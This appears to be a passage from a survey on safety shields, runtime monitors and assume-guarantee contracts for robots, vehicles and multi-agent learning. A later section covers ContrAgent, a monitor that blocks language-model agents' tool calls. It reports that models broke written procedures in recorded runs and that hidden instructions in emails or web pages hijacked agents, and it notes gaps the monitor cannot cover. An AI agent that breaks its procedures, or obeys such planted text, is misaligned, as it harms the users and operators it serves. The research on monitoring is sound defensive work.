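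Strong assumptions cause false alarms. Suppose the other vehicle fails to yield in 2% of meetings, and in another 10% it brakes late but would have stopped in time. The monitored ego vehicle brakes in both cases. It earns 1 in the remaining 88% of meetings, 0.5 in the 2% where the other vehicle fails to yield, and 0.25 in the 10% where both brake. Its average is 0.915 with no crashes, compared with 0.98 for always going and 0.255 for always waiting. If late braking happened in fewer than about 1.3% of meetings, the monitored vehicle would earn more than one that always goes.

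In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) tested a similar design on a simulated delivery robot. They used a model checker to prove that the robot would never be moving when it met an obstacle, assuming obstacles travel at no more than 0.2 metres per second. During the run, a monitor checked the speed of obstacles within a set radius, and the robot braked if one exceeded the limit.

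The monitor kept the robot safe in some conditions that the original proof did not cover. Collisions still happened when the radius was too small for the robot to brake in time, and when the radius was large but the obstacle was too fast. Aniculaesei and colleagues varied the radius in experiments. Computing the winning region would instead show in advance which combinations of speed and distance leave enough room to avoid a collision.

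### Shields for one agent and for several

A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a safety violation. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines it as a winning strategy that can allow several actions in each state. The most permissive shield allows every action that keeps the system in the winning region. For an ego vehicle at top speed with three cells left, a shield that assumes nothing about the other vehicle allows only braking.

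The ego system can then be a neural network itself. Because the shield allows only safe actions, engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. The shield in effect sets the probability of each dangerous action to zero, so it also works during training, when the network's choices are worst.

With several agents, a *central shield* restricts their joint actions. In the simultaneous bridge game, it blocks only the combination in which both vehicles go. But a central shield needs constant communication between the agents, and the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

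Giving each agent its own shield avoids both problems but can lose coordination. If each vehicle's shield must be safe whatever the other vehicle does, neither vehicle is ever allowed to go. The central shield allows three combinations of actions, two of which get a vehicle across, while the separate shields allow only the one in which both vehicles wait.

Brorholt and colleagues fix this with ordered assume-guarantee reasoning. They contrast their approach with rational verification because learned agents don't always act optimally. Their main example is a line of ten cars, each of which must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. The environment controls the front car at random, and a learned policy controls each of the other nine.

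Without assumptions about the other cars, most of the cars have no safe shield, because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore number the cars from the back. Car 1 has nothing behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. Car 2's shield assumes that car 1 won't hit car 2, which car 1's shield ensures, and so on up the line. Each car relies only on cars with lower numbers, so the reasoning is not circular, and the cars don't have to communicate while driving.

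Separate shields take much less time to compute than a central shield. For three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. A single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

No shielded car broke a safety requirement in the tests. Brorholt and colleagues also trained policies without shields, using a standard algorithm and a penalty for unsafe states. The best of these achieved a cost of 16,854 by accepting some risk of a crash, compared with 26,435 for the best shielded policies. A lower cost means that the cars stayed closer together. Many unshielded policies had costs above 100,000, mainly because of safety penalties.

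The method also worked for a chemical plant with ten storage units that supply one another. A unit can guarantee that it will never run dry only if the units feeding it don't run dry either, so its shield relies on theirs. Computing all the shields took less than a second. In both examples, the researchers had to write each agent's guarantee by hand, and they describe doing so as an art.

### Circular contracts and limited views

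A fixed order doesn't suit every task, because sometimes each agent has to rely on the others. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow this mutual reliance by checking all the agents' promises together. For example, the ego vehicle's shield can let it go if the other vehicle promises always to yield.

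Their algorithm builds a monitor for each promise and combines the monitors with the game. It then repeatedly discards states until every remaining state has a non-empty set of allowed actions for each agent, and any combination of those actions leads to another remaining state. If the starting state remains, the promises are jointly safe. As in the earlier circular proofs, this is sound because every promise is a safety property. The algorithm prepares a library of approved contracts, and during training the agents try several to find which earns the most reward.

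In one of the six test environments, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, heads for a goal. Once the runner enters a doorway, it must always have a route back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary separate shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways, because the other agents might step off their plates. A contract that commits them to staying lets the runner through. In three of the environments, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the safety requirement. Where ordinary shields did exist, the contracts increased the reward, bringing it closer to that of a centrally shielded team. The search considered up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390.

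Separate shields face a further difficulty when each agent sees only part of the state. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), each agent's shield tracks every state consistent with the agent's observations and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Sometimes no such action exists, and the shield fails.

Yang and Yoshida tested this on small grids with agents that chose at random among the allowed actions. Two unshielded agents on a four-by-four grid collided in 72.7% of runs. With a permissive shield and a view of two cells in each direction, they never collided, and both reached their targets in 92.9% of runs. When the agents could see nothing around them, the shields failed in 32.5% of runs. With three agents and a view of one cell, the failure rate was 41.4%. A more cautious shield never failed,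 but it mostly kept the agents in place. Under that shield, two agents with a view of two cells both reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs.

### When one agent has no shield

The theorem by Adalat and colleagues requires every agent to choose only actions that its own shield allows. If the other vehicle is supposed to yield but runs an unshielded network that yields 98% of the time, the shield still lets the ego vehicle go, and the two crash in 2% of meetings. In the plate task, an unshielded agent that steps off its plate can trap the runner behind a closed door.

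An ordered contract limits how many guarantees are lost when one agent has no shield. If car 4 in the line were unshielded, cars 1 to 3 would keep their guarantees, because none of them relies on a car ahead of it, but cars 5 to 9 would lose theirs. Designers can therefore put an unshielded agent last in the order, as with the front car, which the others follow safely whichever of the model's accelerations it chooses.

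At the bridge, this means the ego vehicle's shield can't rely on the other vehicle at all, so in the simultaneous version the ego vehicle has to wait. If there is an approach phase, a designer can recover much of the lost reward by monitoring whether the other vehicle keeps its promise. The shield lets the ego vehicle continue while the promise holds and makes it brake if the promise fails, provided the alarm comes early enough.

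### Temporal contracts for language-model agents

Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent system applies the same ideas to language-model agents that act through software tools. Like the workflow checks described earlier, it enforces its rules whatever the model outputs, but it doesn't need a fixed plan, so it also suits agents that plan as they go. A contract might require approval before any refund and limit each refund to $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks the call before the tool runs and sends the model the reason.

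Some rules are liveness properties, such as "send a confirmation after every refund". This rule is undecided while a confirmation is due and the session is still running. If a confirmation is still due when the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent to send it and records a failure if the agent doesn't.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The written procedure permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

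| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which 23 models had broken the procedures, and the contracts caught about 75% of those runs. In most of the rest, the models had broken rules that no contract expressed.

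Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks in which text hidden in an email or web page tells the agent to do something harmful. Across 22 models, the contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example because they changed only what the agent wrote. Contracts learned from the recorded attacks cut the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on those same attacks, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the contracts would stop new ones.

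Language-model agents can also take actions that can't be undone. ContrAgent checks an agent's call before the tool runs, so it can stop the call in time. However, the failure of an assumption about the environment may show up only in the tool's reply. The monitor can keep that reply from the agent, but it can't undo a payment the tool has already made.

### Recovering from a violated assumption

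Once the ego system is safe, it still has a task to finish. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, describe a robot that revises its assumptions and carries on. When its monitor detects a violation, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. It stops the current action and adds the behaviour it has just observed to the behaviours that the assumption permits.
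2. It tries to synthesise a new strategy from its current position.
3. If none exists, it searches for new skills that would make the task possible, such as a different route, and uses a motion planner to check that it can perform them.
4. If it finds no suitable skills, it stops and reports the problem to the user.

In a test with a real robot that carried a cup between tables, someone moved a stone onto the spot where the robot planned to put a block. Revising the assumption took 0.4 seconds, finding a new skill took 16 seconds and synthesising a new strategy took 1.1 seconds. The delay was acceptable because nothing dangerous happened while the robot stood still. A vehicle approaching the bridge would have to brake before replanning, so being able to recover doesn't allow the alarm to sound any later.

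The method monitors only safety assumptions, and each revision adds only behaviour that the robot has observed. C therefore grows to cover more of what the counterpart actually does, but a learned policy can still do something outside C in a new situation. The revisions are also permanent, so the method handles occasional errors poorly. At the bridge, a single failure to yield would add "the other vehicle may go" to the assumption. The ego vehicle would then wait at every later meeting, even with a counterpart that yields 98% of the time.
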